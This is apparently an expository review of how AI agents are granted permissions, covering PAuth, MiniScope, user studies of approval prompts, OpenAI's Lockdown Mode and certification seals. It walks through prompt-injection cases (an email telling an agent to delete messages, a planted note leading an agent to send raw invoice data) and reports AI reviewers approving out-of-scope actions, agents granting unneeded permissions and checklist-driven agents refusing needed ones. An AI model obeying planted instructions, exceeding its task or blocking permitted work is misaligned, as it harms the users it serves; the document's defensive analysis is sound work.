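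This is good evidence that the matching works, but the researchers wrote the clearer requests themselves and no ordinary users took part. PAuth also relies on users to review every task carefully before submitting it, and people often don't read permission prompts carefully. They would at least have less to read with PAuth. Without it, a user who wanted the same protection would have to check each call to a service, and 44 of the 100 tasks needed three or more calls, including 26 that needed five or more.

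The companies would have to install the system and pay for the translation, which cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task on average, depending on the model. In the version the researchers built, every connected service also receives the full text of each request. If an owner asked her agent to pay the electricity bill and book a medical appointment, the electricity company would see that she wanted the appointment.

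### Searching for the smallest set of permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) takes a less ambitious approach, using the permissions that services already offer. The software sits between the agent and the user's accounts and keeps the real credentials away from the agent. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope works out the smallest set of OAuth permissions that would cover it. The user can refuse these permissions or grant them once, for the session, or permanently.

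MiniScope gives each permission a weight based on how many functions it allows, then finds the set of permissions that covers every step of the plan with the lowest total weight. Suppose a plan involves reading an email and sending a reply, and the mail service offers "read" (10 functions), "send" (3) and "full access" (40). MiniScope would request "read" and "send", with a total weight of 13, instead of "full access", with a weight of 40.

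Developers sometimes request more permissions than their tools need. Zhu and colleagues found six such connectors in ChatGPT and Claude. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector only offered functions for reading messages, but its permissions also let it change and delete them. Language models were also unreliable at choosing permissions. Commercial models found the smallest set needed 70% to 83% of the time, while the two open models did so 20% to 34% of the time.

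MiniScope can stop an attack that needs a permission the user has not granted. In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about a film night, and the email contains an instruction to delete the message afterwards. Deleting requires a new permission, so the user gets a prompt and can refuse. But MiniScope does not check the details of an action covered by a permission the user has granted. If the user has allowed transfers so that the agent can pay for electricity, MiniScope would also let the agent pay a thief. Zhu and colleagues accepted this limit because they feared that prompts about every recipient would lead people to approve everything.

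Some tasks have no single smallest permission. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. For 30% to 33% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the main set of Google tasks, at least two sufficient choices each allowed something the other did not. To read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, an agent can use a permission that covers 286 functions, some of which change data, or a read-only one that covers 565. MiniScope's cost measure would favour the one that can change data.

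Xu generated the tasks from the companies' own tables, so the percentages do not show how often real users would run into this problem. Xu proposes showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access. That may suit a company's security staff, but the owner could not be expected to weigh 286 functions against 565.

### Three older ideas

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that a program should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". PAuth and MiniScope are both based on this principle, called least privilege. *SkillScope* (2026), which quotes their definition, points out that the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. Organisations mostly grant access by job role, because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture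 for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle, because their tasks arrive as text and software can use that text to work out which permissions each task needs.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) extends least privilege beyond the choice of tools to the values in each request and the amount of data returned to the model. To pay the bill, for example, the agent needs this month's amount but not six years of bank statements. Many agents lack such checks. An audit in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that the common frameworks it examined control which tools an agent has but do not, by default, check whether each use is authorised.

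The second idea, contextual integrity, concerns where information goes. Helen Nissenbaum proposed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), an article about public surveillance. The theory defines privacy as information flowing appropriately for its setting, not as secrecy. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) explains that judging a flow requires knowing five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. For example, it is appropriate for the owner's account number to go to the electricity company to pay a bill. If her agent sends the same number to a customer, the change of recipient alone makes the flow inappropriate. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that it may be hard to identify in advance which norms apply, because one instruction can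 lead an agent through several settings at once.

The third idea is to infer permission from something the user does anyway. Roesner, Kohno and colleagues developed it in *User-Driven Access Control* (2012). In their design, an app can include a camera button that the operating system controls. When the user presses it, the app gets one picture without a separate prompt. The button works only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so a malicious app cannot slide it under the user's finger.

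Sharma and colleagues treat writing a task as equivalent to pressing that button, although a sentence is much easier to misread than a button press. Roesner and colleagues also found that access is harder to keep to a minimum when it happens long after the user's action. They proposed controls for scheduled access, such as a monthly text message about the rent. An agent that pays the electricity bill every month without the owner present needs the same kind of controls.

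### Where the approach breaks down

A request such as "deal with my inbox" does not identify particular operations, so the software has little to enforce and must either ask about nearly everything or allow nearly everything. Agents do not reliably ask for the missing limits. In *AM-Bench* (2026), the completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points when a task's goal was unclear, partly because agents stopped to ask for information. When the limits were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance fell by 73.0. If the owner forgets to say that the agent must not promise refunds, it may promise several while dealing with her inbox.

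Automated reviewers have the same difficulty, at least in programming. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewers in three coding agents, which approved 54% to 93% of actions that went beyond the task. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke only rules that nobody had stated, such as a rule against deleting a colleague's files. When the researchers added the missing rules, the reviewers approved 8% to 26% of those actions and also blocked fewer legitimate ones. Stronger models did not produce a similar improvement. But the researchers took the rules from the answer key, and real users would have to think of them themselves.

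Email is difficult even when the request is specific, because a mail provider cannot calculate the right reply to a customer the way a bank can calculate what the owner owes for electricity. PAuth treats anything a language model composes as unpredictable and asks the user about it, so the owner would have to approve each reply or accept a looser check that covered only recipients and attachments.

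Tasks can also change midway. The agent may discover that the electricity company has a new bank account. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between identifying the recipient the user meant and adding a new one. The agent may use the user's address book to find the account of a supplier she named, but an email announcing new bank details should not be able to add a payee. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that grants extra access when the work reaches a part that needs it and withdraws it when that part is finished, but someone must anticipate the need and write it into the task description beforehand.

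Narrow permissions also depend on the service. If a bank offers only a full login or a general right to transfer, MiniScope cannot request anything narrower. Sharma and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that holds the broad permission and passes on only the requests that match the task. This would restrain the agent, but anyone who broke into the intermediary could use the broad permission. It would be safer for the service to check requests itself. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) takes this approach, using credentials that list the actions one task may take and the resources it may use. The researchers supplied those lists themselves and did not try to derive them from ordinary language.

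Deriving the permissions can go wrong even without an attacker. If the owner rents two premises, "the electricity bill" could mean either bill. Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistranslation will nearly always lead to an unnecessary question, because a wrong payment could go through only if it happened to match the wrong rule. This is persuasive for planted instructions, which have no connection with the mistake, but less so for an honest misreading. The agent and the bank interpret the same sentence, perhaps with similar models, so both may choose the wrong premises, and the payment would then match the rule. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent repeat its interpretation before it starts, which could guard against this, but only if the owner reads it.

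A language model may also fail to apply a rule it has interpreted correctly. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. Its explanations mostly mentioned that the action was small or reversible. PAuth avoids this problem by using a model only for the translation and ordinary software for the final comparison.

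Finally, an agent can do harm while staying within its task. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes three ways this happens with private information: the agent gives more detail than necessary, reaches too wide an audience, or reveals enough for the recipient to guess the rest. If the owner asks it to move a customer's appointment, it might tell the customer about the owner's hospital visit, put the visit in a shared calendar, or tell the customer only that the owner has to fast beforehand. Permission to contact the customer and edit the calendar would allow all three.

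The electricity bill carries a similar risk if it arrives by email, because the company hasn't signed the figure. Under PAuth, the agent can read the email first and rewrite the task with the payee and amount highlighted for the owner's approval. If a criminal sent the bill, the highlighted account belongs to the criminal. If the owner approves it, the payment will pass the bank's check because it matches her request exactly.

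## Whether task-based framing improves decisions

Naming the task in a permission request improves decisions only if it helps people tell requests they should grant from those they should refuse. Refusing more requests overall is not enough.

Suppose users grant 80% of warranted requests and 60% of unwarranted ones, and a company tries two new wordings for the requests. With the first, users grant 60% of warranted requests and 37% of unwarranted ones. With the second, they grant 80% and 30%. Both wordings prevent many unwarranted grants, but the first does so only by making users more cautious about all requests.

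Signal detection theory separates a user's caution from their ability to tell warranted requests from unwarranted ones. It assumes that each request gives the user an impression of how reasonable it is, and that the user grants any request that seems reasonable enough to pass a cut-off. The impressions from warranted requests form one bell curve, and those from unwarranted requests form another of the same width. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). A user who becomes more cautious raises the cut-off but does not move the curves, so d′ stays the same.

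The formula is d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*). *H* is the share of warranted requests that users granted, *F* is the share of unwarranted requests they granted, and z converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. For the original wording, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.60) is 0.25, so d′ is 0.59.

| | Warranted requests granted | Unwarranted requests granted | d′ |
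|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 80% | 60% | 0.59 |
| First new wording | 60% | 37% | 0.59 |
| Second new wording | 80% | 30% | 1.37 |

Counting correct decisions would hide this. If the two kinds of request were equally common, the first new wording would raise the share of correct decisions from 60% to 61.5%, even though users would be no better at telling the requests apart. Researchers need to include both kinds of request to calculate d′, and many studies of permission wording have not.

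### Rules set in advance

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested standing rules that people set according to the consequences of an action. In August 2026 Yan recruited US residents through an online panel, excluded anyone who worked in the software industry, and analysed the results for 113 people. Each person supervised a scripted assistant through 18 actions in an imaginary day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading recent bank transactions without being asked.

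One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance. It let eight necessary actions through and left the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, for the participant to decide. The third group began by setting a rule ("do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never") for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

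| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but setting them took time, and Yan found no reliable saving overall.

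The rules blocked so few overreach actions because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions the group faced, the rules blocked 31 automatically, let 15 run and prompted participants about the other 199. Participants approved 133 of these, which accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

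Asking first was often sensible. For spending, a rule of "never" would have stopped the assistant from booking the ride to the airport, and "do it automatically" would have let it buy a lounge pass. But none of the day's tasks required private information. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for it. If all of them had, the assistant would still have finished its work, and 36 of the 148 overreach actions would not have happened. Participants could not have known when they set the rule that the tasks wouldn't require private information, and the small-business owner would not know this about her own agent's tasks either.

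It is harder to explain why this group approved the prompts so often. The table shows how often each group approved each overreach action when asked.

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
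| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of the gap arises because participants whose rule was "never" saw no prompt, and they would probably have refused. But this cannot explain all of it. Even if everyone who was not asked had refused, the standing-rules group would have approved 133 of 245 actions, or 54%, compared with 40% for per-action approval and 46% for automated review. Perhaps people who had just set rules relaxed because they took each prompt as a sign that the rules were working, much as HAT-Lab participants seem to have done with warnings. Yan did not ask the standing-rules group for their reasons.

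Approving overreach is also not always a mistake. Most people in every group were happy for the assistant to call the airport, and someone offered $12 insurance may simply want it. Excluding the airport call, though, the standing-rules group still approved 61% of prompts, compared with 32% and 40% in the other groups. Some participants also went against their earlier answers. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked them about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone in the standing-rules group who had answered "never" later got a prompt, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

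A rough calculation from the results, counting necessary actions as warranted and overreach as unwarranted, gives an overall d′ of about 1.8 for per-action approval, 2.0 for automated review, and at most about 1.6 for standing rules. The figure for standing rules is an upper limit because it counts only the necessary actions blocked by "never" rules, which were 11 of the group's 385. These differences are small, and most of the extra overreach came from a greater readiness to approve actions.

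Yan randomly assigned the first participants to the three groups, but then recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone because it was smaller. These later recruits made up 19 of its 35 members and could have differed from the others. The result holds without them, since among the 94 randomly assigned people, standing rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than per-action approval and 19.0 points less than automated review. These estimates are imprecise, however, because only 16 of the 94 were in the standing-rules group.

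A more serious limit is that the designs differed in several ways at once. The standing-rules group decided earlier, about broad categories instead of single actions, and saw fewer prompts than the group that approved everything, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. All three groups also read the same plain descriptions of each action, with technical names hidden behind an information button, so Yan tested who decides and when but did not compare plain and technical wording.

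No one attacked the assistant, either. It proposed the overreach itself and described it accurately, so a participant who read "Read your private messages" knew what would happen. People approved so much openly described overreach that they would probably do no better against an attacker who disguised it as part of the job. A "never" rule would stop the overreach in both cases if software enforced it reliably.

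Task-based framing depends on the software recognising which tools have which consequences. Yan built a program that used a language model to label tools from their descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, rules based on these labels failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. Yan checked the experiment's labels by hand, so these errors did not affect its results, but they would affect real users.

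### Narrower rules

People may be more willing to commit to a rule if it is narrow and they can see the case that prompted it. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tested such a design, called ConLeash. When an agent is about to email a financial report, an ordinary prompt might offer "allow" or "always allow", and "always allow" covers any attachment to any recipient. ConLeash offers choices that specify which files the agent may send and to whom, then asks again only if the agent goes beyond the chosen limits.

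In the study, 16 people did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. The permissions they gave spared them about 42% of the prompts they would otherwise have seen. Fifteen preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. Participants could also type their own rules, and ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of 48. The other three rules, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to enforce correctly.

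The ConLeash participants committed themselves far more often than Yan's, who left 81% of their rules at "ask me first". The comparison is loose, because the ConLeash participants came from university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and nine of them used AI agents every day. The study also measured which options people chose and liked, not whether they chose correctly, so permanently allowing the wrong folder would have counted toward the 46.3% just as allowing the right one would. A narrow permission does limit the damage from a wrong choice, but that benefit comes from enforcing the permission rather than from better decisions.

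### Showing the consequence of one action

The closest test of describing a single action by its consequence comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In one example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A note with planted instructions leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send it. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

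The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each of them one of four approval screens. Every participant judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. The first screen briefly described the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth had the same facts as the third, but organised them around a statement of the consequence. In the example, the statement was that the file contained raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Participants had to judge for themselves whether that broke the user's instruction.

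| Screen | Legitimate requests approved | Harmful requests approved | d′ | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.26 | 16.3 seconds |
| With exact details | 90.0% | 43.3% | 1.45 | 23.4 seconds |
| With instruction and log | 87.5% | 32.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 seconds |
| Organised by consequence | 85.8% | 24.2% | 1.77 | 33.2 seconds |

From the first screen to the last, participants became somewhat more cautious, approving fewer legitimate requests, but they also seem to have got better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones, as d′ rose by about 0.5. Most of the fall in harmful approvals came from the added information. The last step, which changed only how the screen presented that information, reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The study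 had 120 harmful requests per screen and would have needed about 450 to detect a difference of this size reliably, even if every decision were independent.

The statement also did not help in the hardest cases, where the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement. The statements in the study were always accurate, which they would not be in practice. When Hossain and colleagues tested the software meant to produce them, it detected 89.2% of violations. They warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead people, and propose testing whether users notice the errors.

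They do not report how many of their volunteers had technical training. People also might not keep reading for half a minute per request when harmful requests are rare. At that pace, approving the 18 actions in Yan's experiment would take ten minutes, but the people who approved all of them spent less than two and a half.

### What a stated purpose does

For more than a decade, researchers have studied the effect of adding a reason to smartphone permission requests. In *Expectation and Purpose* (2012), Lin, Amini and colleagues asked 179 Android users about popular apps' access to contacts, location and the phone's identification number. They told one group only that an app used the data, and told the other group why as well, based on their own analysis of what the app did with it.

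People who knew the purpose felt more comfortable with all four kinds of access in the study, which counted satellite and network location separately. On a scale from −2 to +2, average comfort with access to the identification number rose from −0.10 to 0.47. Average comfort with a dictionary app's use of location rose from −0.83 to 0.80 when people learned that the app showed them words that others nearby were looking up. Many had assumed the app used location for advertising, so in that case the explanation corrected a mistake.

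But comfort rose most for the identification number, which at least 42 of the 56 apps used for advertising or market research. People were least comfortable with that purpose, though on average they preferred being told it to being given no reason. So an explanation can reassure people even when the reason has little to do with what they want from the app.

That creates a problem when the company asking for access also writes the explanation. *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior* (Tan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) examined such explanations. *The Power of Words* (Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel, 2025) summarises earlier research as showing that any explanation from a developer tends to raise approvals, whether or not it is meaningful.

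Elbitar and colleagues ran an experiment that varied the parts of an explanation separately. They showed 960 people from 31 countries four requests for access each, drawn from 320 combinations of wording. Some requests gave a specific purpose, such as scanning documents, while others said only that the app needed access to work correctly. Some also promised that the app did not collect personal data or send it outside the phone.

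Stating a specific purpose made participants feel better informed and slightly more satisfied with their decisions, but did not reliably change what they granted. Adding the promise did reliably increase approvals. The study's statistical model implies that a typical participant would approve about 64% of requests with the most basic wording and about 72% with the promise added, even though participants saw no proof that the promise was true. A sentence directing participants to the privacy policy on a website also made them feel better informed, though it contained no information about the app.

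A dishonest app can make the same promise as an honest one. If the promise raised approvals of both from 64% to 72%, people would still be unable to tell the two apart (d′ would remain zero), and they would grant more unwarranted access while feeling better informed. Elbitar and colleagues could not measure d′ because none of their requests had a correct answer. They recommend that app stores check such promises before users see them.

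Wording seems to matter most when people don't understand the request. *Analysing the Influence of Loss-Gain Framing on Data Disclosure Behaviour* (Bongard-Blanchy, Sterckx and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 848 people saw permission requests that emphasised what they would gain by agreeing, what they would lose by refusing, or neither. The emphasis affected decisions only when the request was hard to understand. In those cases, emphasising the loss made people more likely to share data, while emphasising the gain made them less likely to, perhaps because it made them suspicious. Much of what an agent asks for is hard for lay users to understand, so they may be especially open to this kind of influence.

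There is better evidence that plain wording helps people understand what they are agreeing to. In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned 67 Android users to see either Android's standard permission screen or a new summary. The summary used simpler terms, left out minor permissions, and gave the purpose of each remaining permission and the number of other users each one had surprised. On questions about what the apps could access, participants scored an average of about 67% with the standard screen and 91% with the summary, and most summaries took less time to read. Participants who saw the summary also mentioned privacy more often when explaining whether they would recommend an app, in 32 of 100 answers compared with 15 of 100 for the standard screen.

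This experiment comes closest to comparing plain wording with technical wording, although the summary changed several other things. It measured understanding, but it can't show whether decisions improved, because recommending a game to a friend has no right answer. Simpler language also doesn't always work at first reading. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026), a randomised study of 293 people, tested them on privacy policies and let those who scored below 80% try again. The largest average improvement came with a version that added plain explanations and divided the policy into paced sections, which is more reading than most people would accept in a permission prompt.

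### The untested comparison

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to task-based or technical wording for the same agent permission and then measured which requests they granted. Whether task-based framing improves access decisions is therefore untested.

Testing whether task-based wording improves decisions would not be difficult. Wu and colleagues included both warranted and unwarranted requests, but did not vary whether the wording named a task. Researchers could show half the participants "Allow your agent to make transfers from your account" and the other half "Let your agent pay this month's electricity bill". Some requests would fit the participant's task and others would not. They would also need to vary whether the permission was actually limited to the bill. If participants granted an unlimited permission more often because the request mentioned the electricity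 bill, the task-based wording would have made their decisions worse.

Existing evidence gives some reason to expect that task-based framing would make people more willing to grant access without helping them judge whether they should. Stated purposes make people more comfortable and promises make them more willing to agree, even when the permission is broad. Results were more encouraging for screens that gave people accurate details about the particular action, such as what a file contained and where it would go. "Send your March bank statement to an address you have never written to" would probably help an account owner more than "Finish replying to your supplier", although the second names her task.

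A company that only rewords its permission requests has no good evidence that its users will be safer. The case for rewording is stronger when the new wording describes a limit that software enforces, because the limit holds even if the user doesn't read the request.

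## Protections that do not depend on the user's judgment

Even when software enforces a limit, someone has to decide what it should be. That may be the account provider, the agent's maker, a second AI model, an outside tester or a court. The protection depends on how well they judge and what they could lose if they judge badly.

### Limits on damage

A spending cap reduces how much a user needs to know. In the earlier budgeting example, the small-business owner could gain $5 a month but lose $5,000, so she could accept a risk of misuse of at most 0.1% a month. If her bank let the agent move at most $100 a month, that threshold would rise to 5 ÷ 100, or 5%. She still wouldn't know whether the risk was 0.01% or 1%, but she could say yes in either case. The cap wouldn't stop the agent from leaking her statements, though.

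| Limit | Who makes the judgment | What software enforces | What the user must still understand | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | The user or the bank, once | Payments above the cap fail | Whether the cap covers each payment or the total | The arithmetic is sound, but no trial seems to have measured losses |
| Read-only access | The account provider | The service rejects any change | That the agent can still leak what it reads | Zhu and colleagues found connectors that held more permissions than their tools used |
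| Undo | The user, afterwards | Software keeps the earlier version | That something went wrong, while there is time to reverse it | Zhong and colleagues' tests with coding agents |
| Purchase approval in ChatGPT Wallet | The user, each time | No payment without a face or fingerprint check | Whether the shop, item and price are right | No published results |

Read-only access protects a user less when the agent has other tools. An agent that can only read a user's mailbox can't email her bank statements to a thief, but if it can also fill in forms on websites, it can send them that way.

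Undoing an agent's action requires the user to notice the problem in time. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that in December OpenAI added a view where users can monitor, stop or redirect a dot's background tasks. This helps only while the user is watching, but a delay would give them more time to notice a problem. British banks may hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reason to suspect fraud, and an agent's maker could similarly hold any attachment addressed to a stranger for an hour.

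ChatGPT Wallet still relies on the user, but it asks her about things she understands. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that the payment network issues the substitute card number only after she approves a purchase. A misled dot therefore has no card number to leak before she approves, and it can't complete a Wallet purchase alone. But if a planted instruction sent it to a fake shop offering the right television at a plausible price, nothing on the approval screen would look wrong. She would then have to rely on the card's ordinary dispute process, which OpenAI promises in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) to preserve for eligible disputes.

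*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Users would then decide once, in advance, and the quality of the default limits would matter a great deal.

### Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels

OpenAI offers a stricter limit in Lockdown Mode, which it launched for organisations in February 2026 and extended to personal accounts in June. The setting turns off live web browsing, agent mode, file downloads and several other features that an attacker could use to get data out. Web searches use only stored copies of pages, so no request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes these restrictions as deterministic, meaning they don't depend on a model's judgement.

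Willison, who had criticised defences that work only 99% of the time, approved of Lockdown Mode. In *OpenAI Help* (2026), Willison explained that data theft by prompt injection needs three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Lockdown Mode removes the third, which is usually the easiest to remove without making the system useless. Willison also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings must lack robust protection against a determined attacker.

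Lockdown Mode doesn't stop planted instructions from reaching the model. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, acknowledges that a malicious line in an uploaded file could still lead ChatGPT to give a wrong answer. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that the mode will prevent all data leaks. On personal accounts, the mode blocks live access to outside services and changes through connected apps when these conflict with its protections, and it disables shopping agents and ChatGPT's finance feature. With the mode on, the owner could discuss a confidential contract, but she couldn't have an agent answer her email.

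She would also have to know that the setting exists and decide that she needs it. OpenAI says that most users don't need it and that it is meant for people such as executives and security teams. That advice makes sense for someone who never connects an account, but it is harder to apply to a bookkeeper with 30 clients' tax records in her inbox, who may not think of herself as a target. Users can also switch the setting off for a single chat in a couple of clicks, so an impatient user can remove the protection when a task needs a blocked feature. OpenAI has published no figures on how many people use the setting or how often they switch it off.

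OpenAI's Elevated Risk labels don't block anything, so every decision stays with the user. OpenAI attaches them to features whose dangers it thinks the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. In the settings of its coding agent Codex, for example, the internet access option has a label and an explanation of what changes and what could go wrong. The labels are still useful because they show which features OpenAI considers unusually risky, and a lay user could leave those features off.

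No published study seems to have tested whether people do so. The HAT-Lab results give little reason to expect a static warning to work, and people may assume that a feature without a label is safe, as they assumed that a site with a browser padlock was safe. OpenAI, which profits from the labeled features, plans to remove each label once it decides that its safeguards are good enough for general use.

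### When an AI model answers the permission prompt

Automated review requires less of users than any warning does. In Yan's experiment, it spared participants eight of 18 prompts, and Anthropic's separate check caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. But an agent that operates a phone or computer may also have to answer permission requests from other software, in which case it may be reviewing its own actions.

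*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how well agents do this. The researchers gave four models 67 ordinary tasks in five Android apps, such as setting an alarm or joining a video meeting. Each task ran four times, each time with a different permission request in a pop-up at the third step. One request supported the task, as when the Clock app asked to send notifications so the alarm could alert the user. The other three did not, as when Clock asked for the microphone so people could stop alarms by voice. No attacker was involved, and the pop-ups described the requests accurately.

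The researchers then repeated the test with two additions to the agent's instructions. One was a sentence asking it to consider whether the task required the permission. The other was a four-step checklist that ended with an order to refuse anything not strictly necessary. Each table cell gives the share of needed permissions granted, followed by the share of unneeded permissions granted.

| Model | Original instructions | One-sentence reminder | Four-step checklist |
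|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% / 69% | 94% / 23% | 32% / 0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 96% / 56% | 93% / 18% | 53% / 2% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74% / 27% | 68% / 16% | 28% / 1% |
| GPT-5 | 68% / 26% | 35% / 3% | 16% / 0% |

The reminder made the models more cautious and also better at telling needed permissions from unneeded ones. Qwen's d′, which measures this ability, rose from about 1.5 to 2.4, and GPT-5's rose from about 1.1 to 1.6. But GPT-5 then refused about two thirds of the permissions its tasks needed. The checklist nearly eliminated unneeded grants but blocked many or most of the needed ones, which would leave a user with problems such as alarms that never alert her.

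The models also seem to have relied on something like a trust cue. In one comparison, the Calendar app asked for the user's contacts to share playlists. The models granted the request in 6 of 41 runs when the task was to play music, but in 43 of 56 when the task involved the calendar. Neither task required the contacts, but in the second case the request came from the app the agent was supposed to be using.

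The paper's title attributes the unneeded grants to the models trying to complete their tasks. The models' written reasoning often fits that explanation, though the researchers warn that such reasoning may not show what produced a decision. They used artificial pop-ups, five apps and models that are now outdated, so the percentages probably don't describe today's agents. They propose separating the software that does the task from the software that approves permissions, and sending doubtful requests to the user. The user would then have to judge only those requests, but the researchers didn't test this design.

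### Seals and labels

An outside expert could examine agents on behalf of people who can't, and award a seal to the safe ones. Companies such as TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices this way in the 1990s and 2000s, and the sites displayed the seals to reassure visitors.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman tested whether sites with the TRUSTe seal were more trustworthy than other sites. He compared lists of certified sites from 2006 with data from SiteAdvisor, a service that ran automated tests for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less if it had the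 seal.

His explanation was adverse selection. A seal helps a site that visitors have reason to doubt much more than it helps a well-known shop, so doubtful sites are keener to apply. A strict certifier would reject them, but TRUSTe checked applicants lightly and earned its fees from the sites it approved. A competing scheme, BBBOnline, had tougher requirements, and sites with its seal did seem somewhat safer. The comparison is open to objection because TRUSTe certified privacy policies and SiteAdvisor tested mainly for other kinds of misconduct, though visitors are unlikely to have known the difference. TRUSTe also didn't always do the checking it had promised. In 2014 it settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that it had skipped annual rechecks of certified sites more than 1,000 times.

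Experiments with internet-connected household devices show why sellers benefit from even a weak seal. Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) asked about 3,000 people to choose between hypothetical products such as cameras and televisions, and people were more likely to choose a device with a security label. Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2023) gave 180 participants a financial reason to state honestly what they would pay, and found that they would pay significantly more for devices whose labels described better security and privacy.

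These experiments measured demand, using labels that were accurate by design. They show that people respond to labels, which gives careless or dishonest companies a reason to want one. A seal on agents would protect the owner only if the certifier retested products after each model change, rejected those that failed, and earned the same fee whether they passed or failed.

Morgner and colleagues (2020) proposed a mandatory label that requires almost no testing. It states the date until which the maker guarantees security updates, or that the maker guarantees none. In their study of more than 1,400 people, the date accounted for 8% to 35% of the influence on product choice, depending on how risky the type of device seemed. A buyer can understand a date without knowing anything about security, and anyone can later check whether the company kept its promise. The nearest equivalent for an agent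 might be a promise such as "we refund losses from misuse up to $1,000".

### What independent testers produce

Some outside experts now examine AI companies from the inside. In November 2026 OpenAI announced embedded assessments by four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will evaluate its models' alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developer intends), its safeguards and its monitoring systems.

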